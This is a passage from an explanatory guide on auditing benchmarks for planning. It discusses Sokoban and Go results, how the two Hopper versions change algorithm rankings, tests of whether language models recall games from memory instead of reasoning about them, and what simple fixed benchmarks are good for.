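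Without the pegs, the plain agent solved about half of the large Sokoban levels. Both hinted agents solved about 90%, and the random hints worked slightly more reliably than the expert's. With the pegs, the plain agent solved only a small fraction of the levels, and the expert's hints were more useful than the random ones. On a seven-by-seven Go board, only the agent with expert hints made progress, reaching a win rate of about 60% after four million games.

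The plain agent might have failed even if it could plan. Mirza and colleagues point out that model-free agents solve over 90% of the hardest levels in ordinary Sokoban and that the individual movements aren't especially difficult. They blame the combination of solving the puzzle and controlling the movements. In Go, the plain agent won only about one game in a thousand, so it rarely had a success to learn from.

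A task that combines a puzzle with movement is sensible for building robots that carry out plans, but it is a poor way to measure planning alone. It also takes a lot of computation, since each large Sokoban run took 15 billion steps, or about 11 days on specialised hardware. Designers who use such a task should also test the puzzle and the movements separately.

### The same robot with a different ranking

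A designer can change which algorithm performs best without adding a new difficulty. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares two standard versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The Gym version ends the episode when the robot falls, while the DeepMind Control version lets the episode continue, adds a joint and uses a different reward.

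Over 30 runs per algorithm, the model-free SAC solved the Gym version but struggled on the DeepMind Control version. MBPO and ALM, which both learn a model, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind Control version. A researcher's conclusion about whether learning a model helps could therefore depend on which version they used.

Removing the rule that ends Gym episodes after a fall substantially affected only MBPO. SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, so the rule, though the obvious explanation, doesn't seem to account for all the results. Voelcker and colleagues also mention that TD-MPC2, a different model-based method, does well on DeepMind Control, so that version isn't too hard for learned models in general.

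These results are weak evidence about whether hopping requires planning, because the algorithms differ in much more than their use of a model. A better comparison would be to switch planning on and off in a single agent, as in step 5, on several versions of the task. If performance drops without planning in only one version, the claim should be limited to that version.

### Games a language model already knows

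For a language model, the easiest policy may be to recall what people have written about the game. A designer has to find out whether the model can recall information about the game, whether it uses that information when it plays, and whether it could succeed without it.

The simplest way to check whether a model already knows a game is to ask it questions about the game. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that leading models had near-perfect knowledge of Pokémon Red but correctly answered fewer than 30% of questions about how to progress in two little-documented fan-made Pokémon games. An agent with memory and a hierarchy of goals did not obtain a Pokémon, the first major milestone, in either fan-made game.

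That failure may have causes other than missing knowledge. Ashok and colleagues also gave models 500 short tasks across ten commercial games, and the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of them. Many failures came from misreading the screen or lining up badly with an object. The models also came from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so stronger models may do better.

Knowing a game also doesn't guarantee good play. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge on three of ten questions about adventure games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none, yet Claude played better. In one case GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it.

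Another check is to disguise the game but keep its rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes this experiment with tic-tac-toe. Models often named the original game in their reasoning when the disguise was mild, such as replacing X and O with other letters. They named it far less often under heavier disguises, but played about equally well. Recognising the game therefore doesn't seem to have affected their play much, although a model may recognise a game without naming it.

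A designer who replaces a game's terms with misleading words is also testing whether the model can ignore what those words usually mean. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could predict a game's state several moves ahead after its terms had been replaced. Accuracy fell only slightly overall, but it fell most when the replacements were ordinary words whose meanings conflicted with the rules, and least when they were random strings.

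Chess makes it possible to vary familiarity without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions reached by 20 random moves and absent from the database
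- positions with pieces placed at random

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them at low reasoning settings, played worse as positions became less familiar. In the random placements, models with little or no reasoning were close to choosing legal moves at random, and every model made illegal moves much more often.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But their random placements can leave the player to move in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. Some of the increase in illegal moves may come from these checks rather than from unfamiliarity. Matching the three sets for checks and the number of legal moves would help separate the two causes.

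Models are much less likely to know the rules of a new game already, which is one reason ARC-AGI-3 uses new games. *OmniGameArena* (2026) reports that models could recognise games in existing benchmarks from screenshots and describe their rules, and that purpose-built games reduced this considerably. But a new game with familiar rules can still reward common sense. *Learn2Play Bench* therefore includes rules that contradict it, such as a workplace where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), defeating a large enemy may require a small weapon, and researchers can replace all the names with nonsense syllables to check whether the words provide clues.

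Designers can still use some famous games. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) includes *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game whose dialogue is widely available online. At first, models' scores correlated with how well they had memorised the text. The correlation disappeared after the researchers masked names, paraphrased the dialogue and required the models to reason.

### What simple fixed benchmarks are good for

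A benchmark that fails this audit may still be useful. CartPole doesn't test planning or memory, but it runs quickly and has known solutions. If a new learning algorithm can't balance the pole, the programmer should probably look for a bug before running a larger experiment.

Fixed levels are also useful for studying how agents learn. A hard level with a rare reward tests exploration without also requiring the agent to generalise to new levels. Small deterministic tasks let researchers calculate the best possible return exactly, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

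Sometimes performance on the fixed task itself is what matters. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark, which represents a wider class of problems, from a test environment for a particular application. If a robot will always move the same part between the same two machines, an engineer can reasonably prefer a memorised sequence of movements to a planner, as long as the sequence is reliable and safe.
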